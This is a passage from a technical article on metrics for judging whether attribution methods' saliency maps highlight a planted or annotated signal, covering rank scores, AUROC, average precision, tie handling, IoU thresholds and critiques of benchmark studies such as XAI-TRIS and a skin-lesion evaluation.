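Clark and colleagues created XAI-TRIS to test whether attribution methods highlight pixels that have no relation to the label. The signals are tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in 64×64-pixel greyscale images. Each dataset has 40,000 images and two classes, and the benchmark defines the classes in four ways:

| Scenario | How the signal determines the class |
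|---|---|
| Linear | One class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. The shape is added to the background. |
| Multiplicative | The shapes and positions are the same, but the shape scales the background's values. |
| XOR | Every image has both shapes. In one class they have the same sign (both added or both subtracted), and in the other they have opposite signs. |
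| Rigid | Each image has a T or an L at a random position, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees. |

In every scenario except the multiplicative one, the image is a weighted sum, x = α · signal + (1 − α) · background, with the signal and background first put on a common scale. Clark and colleagues chose α for each dataset so that the models reached an average test accuracy of at least 80%. They also blur the shapes slightly and include the blurred edge in the mask. In the linear and multiplicative scenarios, the mask covers both possible positions, as Zhou and colleagues' mask for watermarks does.

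The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet, which makes 12 datasets. The smoothed noise is the most important because its neighbouring pixels are correlated, so pixels outside the shape contain information about the noise inside it. A model can use those outside pixels, which statisticians call suppressor variables, to cancel that noise.

Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is noise. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so a linear model gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1. A map based on these weights makes the inputs look equally important, although x₂ on its own contains no information about the signal.

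Clark and colleagues count any relevance on x₂ as a false positive, because they consider an input important only if it is statistically associated with the label. This makes sense for someone using the map to learn about the world. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that detects epilepsy in one region of the brain and uses an unaffected region to remove noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted might conclude that both were diseased.

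But the model's output changes when x₂ changes, so an accurate map of the model would include x₂. Because XAI-TRIS masks include only what determines the label, an accurate map may get a low mass score when the background is smoothed.

### How the methods ranked

Clark and colleagues scored 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model: logistic regression (for the linear scenario only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They took the absolute value of every map and used only images that all the suitable models classified correctly. They measured the earth mover's distance, mass accuracy and precision. Precision is the share of the |G| pixels with the highest absolute relevance that lie in the mask.

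They also scored four maps that don't depend on the model: random noise, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors. These maps serve as a check on the benchmark because they can't explain the model.

No method came first across all scenarios on any of the three metrics. In the rigid scenario with a smoothed background, the model-free Laplace filter had the best distance and mass scores for the fully connected network, and nearly the best for the convolutional one. It also outperformed most methods in the XOR scenario with a smoothed background. On precision, however, most attribution methods beat the model-free maps in most settings, so the methods look noticeably better if precision is the only metric reported.

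The choice of metric affected individual methods too. PatternAttribution, designed partly to handle suppressors, had the best mass accuracy on the linear task with white noise for both logistic regression and the fully connected network, but it did not stand out in the same way on distance. PatternAttribution and the related method PatternNet generally had high precision in the linear and XOR scenarios with white noise, where the shapes are always in the same positions. Both did worse when the shapes appeared at random positions. LIME had low precision throughout, though it did better on the smaller, 8×8-pixel version of the benchmark.

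The strong signal helps explain the Laplace filter's success. The models needed α = 0.375 to learn the rigid task with a smoothed background, compared with 0.02 for the linear task, so the shapes stood out sharply from a smooth surface. Clark and colleagues advise taking the rigid results "with a pinch of salt" for this reason. The filter's success still shows that a high localization score does not prove that a map reflects the model.

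Scores were lower with smoothed noise than with white noise in most settings, and the drop was largest for mass accuracy in the rigid scenario. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. That is plausible, but the signal was also weaker with smoothed noise in three of the four scenarios, because they chose α based on accuracy (in the rigid scenario, α was 0.375 instead of 0.575). Only the XOR datasets have the same α for both backgrounds, so they are a better test of this explanation.

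### Distance and mass on brain scans

Gjølbye and colleagues compared distance and mass on more realistic images. Each 128×128-pixel brain scan in their dataset has three to five artificial lesions, and its class depends on whether the lesions are compact or irregular. They were testing their method, PatternLocal, which starts from a local linear model such as LIME's. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the weight's input and the linear model's output, divided by the output's variance. In the two-input example, the output is s, which is uncorrelated with x₂, so x₂ gets a relevance of zero.

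The table gives their results for a convolutional network, with importance mass error converted to mass accuracy.

| Method | Mass accuracy (higher is better) | EMD / δ_max (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.106 | 0.101 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Gradient | 0.067 | 0.124 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.067 | 0.124 |
| Sobel filter | 0.050 | 0.137 |
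| Laplace filter | 0.044 | 0.131 |
| PatternLocal | 0.031 | 0.166 |
| LIME | 0.029 | 0.171 |

(DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image, and GradientShap averages gradients over random baselines.)

The two metrics rank the methods almost identically here, differing only on those with very similar scores, such as the two edge filters. But their absolute scores give very different impressions. Integrated Gradients puts 89% of its relevance outside the lesions, yet its distance score would be 0.90 on the scale that Clark and colleagues use. Its normalized distance of 0.101 means that, in an image of this size, the relevance must be moved about 18 pixels on average, which is far for a small lesion.

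PatternLocal and LIME came last on both metrics. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect this is because both methods assign some relevance to every patch, and the many low values add up. Map C has the same problem. When they kept only the patches with a relevance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the lowest distance. The gradient-based methods also improved on mass, but their scores became extremely variable.

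People who use LIME often look only at the top few patches, so a cutoff is reasonable to test. However, the 0.9 cutoff moved the researchers' own method from near the bottom to the top on distance, and a single cutoff doesn't show whether the result would hold at 0.5 or 0.8. They had also tuned the adjustable methods to minimize the distance to the true mask, which helps methods with more settings. PatternLocal had four, while the plain gradient and Guided Backprop had none.

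## Scores based on pixel rank

A few extreme values can dominate a mass score. Rank scores avoid this by using only the order of the pixels from highest to lowest relevance. For example, raising map B's highest pixel from 5 to 50 changes none of its rank scores, because that pixel already ranked first.

### Relevance rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues introduced relevance rank accuracy alongside their mass score. The algorithm has five steps:

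1. Count the pixels in the mask and call this number K, so K = |G|.
2. Sort all the pixels in the image from highest to lowest relevance.
3. Take the first K pixels.
4. Count how many of them lie in the mask.
5. Divide that count by K.

For the three small maps, K = 10. Map A's ten highest pixels are its spike and nine weak pixels outside the mask, so it scores 0.1. Map B's top ten are nine signal pixels and one outside pixel, so it scores 0.9. Map C's top ten are six signal pixels, the two outside pixels at 4 and two of the many pixels at 0.5, so it scores 0.6. Map A had the best mass accuracy but ranks last on this score. The precision that Clark and colleagues report for XAI-TRIS is the same score computed on absolute values.

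Precision is the share of selected pixels that lie in the mask, and recall is the share of mask pixels that are selected. Their denominators usually differ, but here the mask contains K pixels and the selection is the top K, so each selected pixel outside the mask displaces exactly one mask pixel. If the selection and the mask have h pixels in common, then precision, recall, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, all equal h/K.

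Rank accuracy reaches 1 only if the top K pixels are exactly the pixels of the mask. Arras and colleagues present both of their metrics as requiring only that most of the relevance lie on the object, without having to match its outline, but this is true only of mass accuracy. If a model uses only one corner of a cube, a faithful map may therefore get a low rank accuracy, although giving the rest of the cube slightly more relevance than the background would raise the score to 1.

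### The link to intersection over union

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that two regions share divided by the number in either. If the top K pixels and the mask share h pixels, the two regions together cover K + K − h pixels. Writing r for the rank accuracy h/K gives

IoU = h / (2K − h) = r / (2 − r).

The small maps therefore have IoUs of 0.053 (A), 0.818 (B) and 0.429 (C). IoU always rises with r, so at this cutoff the two scores put any set of maps in the same order.

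Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, call this IoU the "localization score". Their model detects two kinds of premature heartbeat in recordings of about eight seconds, or 2,049 data points. The score, which is rank accuracy on a different scale, is the IoU between the n points that the abnormal beats in a recording occupy and the n points with the highest relevance.

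Mean rank accuracy and mean IoU over many maps can still order methods differently, because the formula gives extra weight to high scores. Suppose one method has a rank accuracy of 0.5 on each of two images, while another has 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second. The first method has the better mean rank accuracy (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the better mean IoU (0.41 against 0.33).

For the same reason, a published mean IoU does not determine the mean rank accuracy exactly. Applying the inverse formula, r = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), to the mean IoU gives an upper limit. Grad-CAM had the best mean localization score in the heartbeat study, 0.485, which corresponds to a mean rank accuracy of at most 0.653. Integrated Gradients scored 0.224, which corresponds to at most 0.365.

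The study also shows what rank accuracy adds to the pointing game. KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME, put its highest point on an abnormal beat 39.8% of the time, compared with 18.6% for random relevance. But its localization score was 0.116, compared with 0.109 for the random baseline, so the rest of its top-ranked points were little better than random.

### Choosing the number of pixels in advance

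Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie in the mask, where the experimenter chooses k in advance instead of using the size of the mask. The PyPI description of Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, credits this metric to *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (2021), which measures how much concepts such as trees, people and windowpanes influence a model's guess at a photograph's location. A fixed k suits that purpose because the same top pixels can be divided among all the concepts in the picture.

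With planted signals, the choice of k can decide which map wins.

| k | A | B | C | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.1 (average over ties) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

At k = 1, the score is the same as the pointing game. At k = 5, map C scores highest because its five highest pixels all lie on the signal, and the four signal pixels it misses don't affect its score. At k = 10, the score equals rank accuracy, and map B scores highest.

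If k is larger than the mask, the top k pixels of even a perfect map must include some outside it, so the score cannot exceed |G|/k. This limit varies between images when the masks vary in size, as they do in CLEVR-XAI. With k = 1,000, a perfect map would score 0.04 on the smallest target object in the simple questions, 0.43 on one of average size and 1 on the largest. The average score over the dataset would therefore depend heavily on object size.

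Some software divides by the size of the mask instead of k. The evaluation metrics library metrax calls this version recall at k. At k = 5, the small maps score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.5 is the highest possible score because five pixels can cover at most half of the ten-pixel mask.

Setting k = |G| avoids both ceilings and is the natural default when the mask is exact. A smaller k is reasonable if the model probably needs only part of the signal. In that case, k should be no larger than the smallest mask in the dataset (40 pixels for the CLEVR-XAI targets), and the experimenter should choose it before seeing the results.

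### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses every cutoff, whereas rank accuracy uses only one. The curve plots the share of mask pixels selected against the share of pixels selected outside the mask as the threshold falls from the highest relevance to the lowest.

*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017), which concerns maps that predict where people look in an image, describes the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as a series of two-way choices. For a planted signal, each choice pairs a pixel in the mask with a pixel outside it. The map gets 1 point if the mask pixel has the higher relevance, half a point if the two tie, and nothing otherwise. AUROC is the average score over all pairs.

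The small maps have 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs:

- **A:** The spike wins all 90 of its comparisons. Each of the nine signal pixels at 0 loses to nine outside pixels and ties with 81, which earns 40.5 points. The score is (90 + 9 × 40.5)/900 = 0.505.
- **B:** Each signal pixel loses to one outside pixel and beats 89, so the score is 890/900 = 0.989.
- **C:** Six signal pixels win every comparison and four lose every comparison. The score is 540/900 = 0.600.

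AUROC penalizes gaps in the map. If a map marks a fraction q of the signal and leaves everything else at zero, the unmarked signal pixels tie with the background and the score is q + (1 − q)/2. Marking a quarter of the signal gives only 0.625. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) reports a comparable effect for maps of human gaze. Setting a random 75% of the above-average pixels to zero lowered AUROC from 0.92 to 0.67.

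The same paper observes that AUROC largely ignores false positives with low values. This holds when the signal pixels rank above the false positives, but in map C the faint background outranks the four signal pixels with value 0. Setting that background to 0 would raise AUROC from 0.600 to 0.796. A background of 0.000001 would lower AUROC as much as one of 0.5, because AUROC depends only on the order of the pixel values.

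### Average precision on small signals

AUROC can be misleadingly high when the signal is small. For example, in a 100×100-pixel image with a 10×10-pixel signal, a map might rank some pixels outside the signal above the entire signal and the rest below it.

| Outside pixels ranked above the signal | AUROC | Average precision | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.309 | 0 |
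| 500 | 0.949 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.047 | 0 |

In the third row, the map's most prominent region is five times the size of the signal and misses it completely. AUROC is still 0.949 because it counts the 500 misplaced pixels as a share of all 9,900 pixels outside the mask, most of which are easy to rank below the signal.

Average precision compares the misplaced pixels with the signal instead. It is the mean of the precision values at the |G| signal pixels, where the precision at a pixel is the share of pixels down to that point in the ranking that lie in the mask. In the third row, the first signal pixel comes 501st, with a precision of 1/501, and the last comes 600th, with a precision of 100/600, so the mean is low. Average precision's chance level also depends on the size of the mask, while AUROC's is always 0.5.

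AUROC is still useful despite the results in the table, because it distinguishes a signal ranked just below the top from one ranked near the bottom, while rank accuracy gives both a zero. But someone looking at a saliency map mostly sees its highest values, and average precision reflects what they see more closely.

### Three versions of average precision

Software computes average precision in different ways, and the differences can be large when a map contains ties. InterpretDL, a library of attribution methods, uses the function from scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning package, which adds all the pixels with the same relevance at once. (Confusingly, InterpretDL returns this score and AUROC from an evaluator called `PointGame`, which does not report hits or misses.)

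A third version comes from *xaitimesynth*, a package for planting signals in time series (Baer, 2026). The code on its *Metrics* page also adds tied points all at once, but it joins neighbouring points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines and measures the area underneath.

| Version | A | B | C | Same value everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time, averaged over random orders of tied pixels | 0.204 | 0.798 | 0.634 | 0.138 |
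| Tied pixels added together (scikit-learn) | 0.190 | 0.909 | 0.640 | 0.100 |
| Tied pixels added together, straight lines (xaitimesynth) | 0.595 | 0.955 | 0.820 | 0.550 |

Map B scores higher under scikit-learn's treatment of ties because its ten signal pixels have the same value and enter together, with a precision of 10/11. If their values differed even slightly, they would enter separately, with precisions of 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 10/11, and the score would fall to 0.798.

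The straight lines cause a more serious problem. Map A has a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.1 and a precision of 0.1 at a recall of 1, with nothing in between. The line between these points includes precisions that the map never reaches. A map with the same value everywhere has no information about the signal but scores 0.55, although the documented baseline is the share of points in the mask (0.1 here). The three versions give similar results for maps with few ties, but sparse and patch-based maps need one of the first two.

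### Ties in the ranking

Ties also affect rank accuracy, because the order of tied pixels is undefined. Arras and colleagues define the metric with strict inequalities, which assumes that every pixel has a different value. LIME breaks this assumption by giving every pixel in a patch the same value, and methods that cut off negative values can leave much of the image tied at zero.

Suppose a LIME map's top patch has 1,000 pixels and covers a 428-pixel signal. Rank accuracy uses the top 428 pixels, but all 1,000 are tied, so the score can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on which ones the software selects. A sorting routine that keeps tied pixels in their original order has the same bias towards the top of the image as `argmax` in the pointing game. The rank accuracy function in xaitimesynth uses NumPy's `argpartition`, which does not guarantee which tied elements it includes in the top K.

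A fair rule is to average over all possible orders of the tied pixels. This doesn't require any random sampling. Let t be the relevance of the k-th pixel in the ranking, and count four things:

- a, the number of pixels above t
- a_G, the number of those that lie in the mask
- b, the number of pixels exactly equal to t
- b_G, the number of those that lie in the mask

The top k must include all a pixels above t and k − a of the b tied pixels. On average, a fraction b_G/b of these lie in the mask, so

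average score = [a_G + (k − a) · b_G/b] / k.

For the LIME map, a = 0 and the score is 428/1,000 = 0.428. For map A at k = 20, the score is [1 + 10 × 9/90]/20 = 0.1, although individual orders of the tied pixels give scores from 0.05 to 0.5. Under the formula, a map of zeros gets a rank accuracy equal to the area fraction p, the average for a random ranking.

AUROC needs no such correction because it gives each tied pair half a point, which is the average over random orders. If the software cannot apply the formula, shuffling the tied pixels with a fixed random seed is a reasonable substitute. Keras' `MeanReciprocalRank`, a ranking metric for recommendation systems, shuffles ties by default and accepts a seed.

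Saving a map at reduced precision can create ties between pixels. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* compared gaze-prediction maps at full precision with the same maps reduced to 256 evenly spaced values, as in an ordinary 8-bit image. The best model's AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.879, probably because large areas with very small values all ended up in the lowest bin. Rescaling the maps before this reduction, so that every value was equally common, almost eliminated the loss.

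The effect could be much larger for gradient maps with an extreme outlier. If one pixel's value is 1,000 times larger than any other, the 8-bit version may contain only that pixel and zeros. Researchers should therefore score the original values rather than saved images.

### Transformations that preserve the order

All the scores in this section stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the map. The proof is short. Let φ be a function for which φ(u) > φ(v) whenever u > v. Then:

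1. If R_i > R_j, then φ(R_i) > φ(R_j), and if R_i = R_j, then φ(R_i) = φ(R_j). Every pair of pixels keeps its order, and tied pixels remain tied.
2. The top k pixels are therefore the same as before, with the same ties at the cutoff. This fixes rank accuracy and top-k intersection.
3. Every comparison between a mask pixel and an outside pixel has the same result, which fixes AUROC.
4. The pixels at or above any given pixel in the ranking are the same, so precision and recall are the same at every step. This fixes average precision in all three versions.

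Multiplying a map by a positive constant, adding a constant and taking the logarithm of positive values are all strictly increasing transformations. So is min-max normalization, which shifts and scales a map to run from 0 to 1. Mass accuracy is much less robust to such transformations than the rank scores are. Adding 1 to every pixel of map A lowers its mass accuracy from 0.526 to 20/119 = 0.168 but leaves its rank scores unchanged.

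Rescaling a saliency map by a positive constant doesn't change its AUROC, but taking absolute values can if the map has negative values, because a pixel at −5 may move from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Quantus offers both normalization and absolute values as settings for its AUROC function. Clipping the highest values turns different values into ties without reversing the order of any pair.

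These scores are stable, but they ignore how strongly a map favours the signal. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) gives an example of two gaze-prediction maps with the same pattern but different strengths, which AUROC cannot distinguish. In a more extreme example, a map has 1.01 on each of the ten signal pixels and 1 on each of the other 90. It gets perfect rank accuracy, AUROC and average precision, although 90% of its relevance lies outside the mask.

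Whether such a map is good depends on what its values mean. If a method's relevance values add up to the model's output, the map attributes most of that output to the background, so a perfect score is misleading. If only the order of the values matters, the constant background is harmless, and a viewer who normalizes the colours will see the signal clearly.

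## Intersection over union and other thresholded scores

Rank scores treat a faint preference for the signal the same as a strong one. Thresholded scores are closer to what a person does when looking at a heatmap, which is to pick out the bright region and judge whether it matches the object. The experimenter chooses a binarization threshold and selects every pixel whose relevance reaches it. If S is the set of selected pixels, intersection over union (IoU) and F1 are

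IoU = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

F1 = 2·|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|)

F1, which medical imaging researchers call the Dice coefficient, is the number of shared pixels divided by the average size of the two regions. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so both scores rank the maps of one image in the same order.

The choice of threshold often matters more than the choice between these scores. The table shows the IoU of the three small maps at thresholds of three fractions of each map's maximum, with F1 in brackets.

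| Map | 0.05 of the maximum | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.053 (0.100) | 0.100 (0.182) | 0.100 (0.182) |
| B | 0.323 (0.488) | 0.323 (0.488) | 0 (0) |
| C | 0.060 (0.113) | 0.500 (0.667) | 0.600 (0.750) |

At a threshold of 0.05, map C's selected region includes its faint background and covers 96 of the 100 pixels, so map B scores much higher. At 0.5, the background is no longer selected and C scores higher. At 0.9, the only pixel still selected in map B is its highest one, which lies outside the mask.

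### Drawing a box around the region

Many photo collections come with bounding boxes instead of outlines. Researchers therefore often draw the tightest box around the selected region and count a hit if its IoU with the annotated box is more than 0.5. Box accuracy is the share of images with a hit.

An IoU threshold of 0.5 is fairly tolerant of errors in position. If the true box is 20×20 pixels, a box of the same size still counts as a hit when it is 6 pixels too far to one side (IoU 0.54), but not when it is 7 pixels off (0.48). A box that lies entirely inside the true box must cover more than half of the true box's area to count as a hit.

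Box IoU can also differ greatly from pixel IoU. A map that selects only the one-pixel outline of a 20×20 square marks 76 of its 400 pixels, so its pixel IoU is 0.19, but its box matches perfectly. If a map selects the whole square and one stray pixel 30 columns to the right, its pixel IoU is 0.998, but the box is now 50 pixels wide, its IoU is 0.4, and the map counts as a miss. Some versions prevent stray pixels from stretching the box by drawing it around only the largest connected group of selected pixels. With a planted signal the exact mask is available, so the box version is useful mainly for comparison with older results.

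### The penalty for marking part of an object

If a map selects a fraction q of the mask and nothing else, its IoU is q. Suppose a model recognises a cube from a quarter of its surface and the map shows exactly that quarter. The map's mass accuracy is 1, but its IoU is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. A sloppier map that selects the whole cube and an equal area of background has an IoU of 0.5. IoU is therefore a poor choice when the model may need only part of the signal.

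A training experiment shows the same preference. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, fine-tuned classifiers with an extra objective that pulls relevance into the object's bounding box. One version pushes the map towards an even value across the whole box, while another maximizes mass accuracy.

The even-fill objective gave the best IoU in almost every configuration, and the mass objective gave the best mass accuracy, which is not surprising because each objective resembles the metric it did best on. On the images that also had exact outlines, the mass objective placed a larger share of the relevance inside the box on the object itself. The models with higher IoU scored higher partly because they highlighted background inside the box.

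Sometimes no threshold can separate the whole object from the background, even on a perfect map. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) give the example of ducks in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. Photographs of ducks usually show water but seldom show feet, so water can be stronger evidence for "duck" than feet are. A map that gave the exact probability of "duck" for each patch would rank the water above the feet, and any threshold low enough to select the feet would also select the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a threshold can select exactly the object only if every part of the object is at least as strong evidence for the class as every part of the background.

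A planted signal on an uninformative background avoids the problem with the water. But if part of the signal is also uninformative, a faithful map may assign that part no more relevance than the background, and then no threshold will separate them.

### Ways of choosing a threshold

There are several common rules for turning a map into a region. The table applies them to the small maps.

| Rule | A | B | C |
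|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of the maximum | 0.100 | 0.323 | 0.500 |
| At least twice the map's mean | 0.053 | 0.323 | 0.500 |
| The top 5% of pixels | 0.071 | 0.364 | 0.500 |
| The fewest pixels that hold half of the total relevance | 0.100 | 0.714 | 0.333 |
| The best threshold for each map | 0.100 | 0.909 | 0.600 |

Setting the threshold at **a fraction of the maximum** makes the selected region depend on one pixel's value. If map B's highest value rose from 5 to 50, a threshold of half the maximum would be 25 and the region would shrink to that pixel, giving an IoU of 0. High fractions favour maps with broad, even plateaus, while low fractions favour maps whose background is very close to zero. The result also depends on how the experimenter first normalizes the map.

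**A percentile** selects a fixed number of pixels whatever their values, so outliers and faint backgrounds matter much less. It favours maps whose top few pixels are right when the percentage is smaller than the mask, and maps that cover the signal when the percentage is about the size of the mask. B overtakes C with the top 10%, which is exactly the size of the mask. A percentage that doesn't match the mask also limits the score. The average target in CLEVR-XAI's simple questions covers 2.6% of the image, so selecting the top 5% gives an IoU of at most 0.52 for a target of that size.

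**A share of the total relevance** selects few pixels from a concentrated map and many from a diffuse one. It lowers the scores of maps with a faint background, as map C shows, because the background holds so much of the total that some background pixels are needed to reach the share. A multiple of the mean also depends on the total, but it selects every pixel above a minimum value instead of adding pixels until they reach a set share.

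**Choosing the best threshold for each method** allows a fair comparison even when the methods' values have different scales. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tried every multiple of 0.05 below 1 and found that 0.05 gave the best box accuracy for both Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. If the threshold is chosen on the same images used to report the score, the score will be slightly too high. The effect is small when one of 19 thresholds is chosen for thousands of images, but choosing a separate threshold for every image inflates the score far more. Users also can't choose thresholds that way in practice, because finding the best one for an image requires its ground-truth mask.

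**A threshold tuned on held-out images**, which Rao and colleagues used, removes the optimism. It favours methods whose values mean roughly the same thing from one image to the next, which is reasonable to reward if people will apply a single cutoff in practice.

The choice of rule still matters after tuning. Fong and Vedaldi used saliency maps to draw a box around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried three rules and tuned each separately for each method on held-out images. The table gives the percentage of images on which the box missed, so lower is better. Their own method searches for the smallest region that removes the class when blurred.

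| Method | Fraction of the maximum | Share of total relevance | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation Backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Guided Backprop | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

(Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls.)

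Their own method came first, second or fourth depending on the rule. Guided Backprop improved by 8.2 percentage points between the worst rule and the best, while Grad-CAM barely changed. The best threshold, as a fraction of the maximum, ranged from 0.05 for Guided Backprop to 0.30 for Grad-CAM and occlusion, so any fixed value would have favoured some of the methods.

### Skin lesions at 19 thresholds

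*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured how much the threshold matters on medical images. Aksoy trained a ResNet-18 network to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions, then scored seven attribution methods on 500 test images, 167 of which showed melanoma. The masks are annotated lesion outlines, not planted signals, so the model may rely on only part of the lesion or on pixels outside it.

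Aksoy scaled each map from 0 to 1, then computed its IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The summary score, AUC-IoU, is the area under the resulting curve. Four of the methods are versions of Integrated Gradients (IG): plain IG; Blur IG, which starts from a blurred image; Guided IG, which follows a path that avoids large gradients; and SmoothGrad IG, which averages over noisy copies of the image.

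| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

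As the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7, XRAI falls from first to second and LIME rises from fourth to first. LIME's score doesn't change, but it moves up because the other methods' regions shrink and lose more of the lesion than of the background.

LIME's score probably stayed constant because its maps contained only two values, so every threshold selected the same pixels. Aksoy attributes the constant score to LIME's use of image patches, but patches with different weights would drop out one by one as the threshold rose, and the scores of XRAI, which also works with regions, fell by almost half. If LIME's maps did have only two values, the study compared six graded maps with one that the software had already turned into a region.

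The abstract warns that the choice of threshold can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points". These percentages are not changes in rank. They come from the relative difference between AUC-IoU and the IoU at one threshold:

relative difference = (AUC-IoU − IoU) / IoU

For plain Integrated Gradients this is −32.9% at a threshold of 0.3 and +202.7% at 0.7, a swing of 235.6 percentage points. The second figure is large mainly because the IoU at 0.7 is only 0.020. Although its swing is the largest of any method, Integrated Gradients ranks last at all three thresholds and on AUC-IoU.

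The relative differences also contain an arithmetic error. The curve runs from 0.05 to 0.95, but Aksoy doesn't divide the area by the interval's width of 0.9 to get an average, so even a perfect map would score only 0.9. This alone explains why LIME's AUC-IoU is 0.141, 10% below its IoU of 0.157 at every threshold. The error lowers every score by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ranking by AUC-IoU.

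Scoring at a single threshold can change the ranking, but the problem is smaller than it appears from the headline figure. The ranking at 0.5 matches the AUC-IoU ranking except that Grad-CAM swaps places with SmoothGrad IG, and Guided IG with Blur IG. Aksoy found no significant difference in AUC-IoU within either pair. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have led to almost the same conclusions here, although 0.7 would have changed the top-ranked method.

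Two other choices make the absolute scores hard to interpret. The study scored maps for both correct and incorrect predictions, although the model detected only 60% of the melanomas, missing about 67 of 167. The study also computed Grad-CAM at the third of the network's four stages instead of at the last convolutional layer. Rebuffi and colleagues' pointing-game results suggest that this could have lowered Grad-CAM's scores considerably.

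### Small and large lesions

Aksoy also divided the images by lesion size. Small lesions covered up to about 7% of the image and large ones at least 14%. The table gives the average AUC-IoU, with each method's rank in brackets.

| Method | Small (133 images) | Medium (160) | Large (207) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 (1) | 0.160 (1) | 0.254 (1) |
| Blur IG | 0.096 (2) | 0.102 (4) | 0.096 (6) |
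| SmoothGrad IG | 0.083 (3) | 0.106 (3) | 0.149 (4) |
| Guided IG | 0.070 (4) | 0.088 (6) | 0.121 (5) |
| LIME | 0.061 (5) | 0.139 (2) | 0.194 (2) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 (6) | 0.099 (5) | 0.171 (3) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.031 (7) | 0.052 (7) | 0.087 (7) |

Blur IG falls from second on small lesions to sixth on large ones, while Grad-CAM rises from sixth to third. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of sizes in the test set. The ranking changes more with lesion size than it does between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, where no method moves more than three places.

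The pattern makes sense for Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid produces regions too big for a small lesion. On small lesions, XRAI leads Blur IG by only 0.010, and the standard error of XRAI's average is about 0.008, which is weak support for Aksoy's conclusion that XRAI "substantially outperformed all alternatives" there. Higher scores on large lesions also don't necessarily mean better maps, because even a random region overlaps a large mask more than a small one.

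### Averaging over thresholds or taking the best

Averaging IoU over all thresholds and taking the IoU at the best threshold both avoid an arbitrary cutoff, but they can rank maps differently. For the small maps, C has the highest average IoU over thresholds from 0 to the maximum, at 0.476, compared with 0.375 for B and 0.095 for A. B has the highest IoU at the best threshold, at 0.909. Only thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 of B's maximum keep the whole signal and exclude the 20 spill-over pixels, so B scores well only in a narrow range. Every threshold includes B's highest pixel, which lies outside the mask, so its best IoU is 10/11 rather than 1.

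AUC-IoU averages over thresholds, which removes the need to choose one, but it still depends on how a method spreads its values. Squaring every value in map C leaves its pixels in the same order but raises its average IoU from 0.476 to 0.532, because the faint background now drops out at a lower threshold. The best IoU over all possible thresholds avoids this problem for a single map because it depends only on the order of the pixels.

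### MaxBoxAcc and PxAP

Choe and colleagues proposed two scores of this kind after studying weakly supervised object localization. In this task, a network learns only from image labels such as "duck", and researchers then use its maps to find the object. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, was the standard method, and later papers reported large gains over it, from 49.4% to 62.3% accuracy on bird photographs (the CUB dataset) and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

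Most of the newer methods hide or erase parts of the image or its features during training so that the network learns to use more of the object, which tends to spread out the map. The threshold was usually 0.2 of the maximum, and at that level a flatter map produces a larger box whether or not it separates the object from the background any better. Thresholds also varied between papers. CAM used 0.2, CutMix used 0.15, another paper searched a grid of values, and another chose its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results".

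MaxBoxAcc is the box accuracy at the best threshold for each method:

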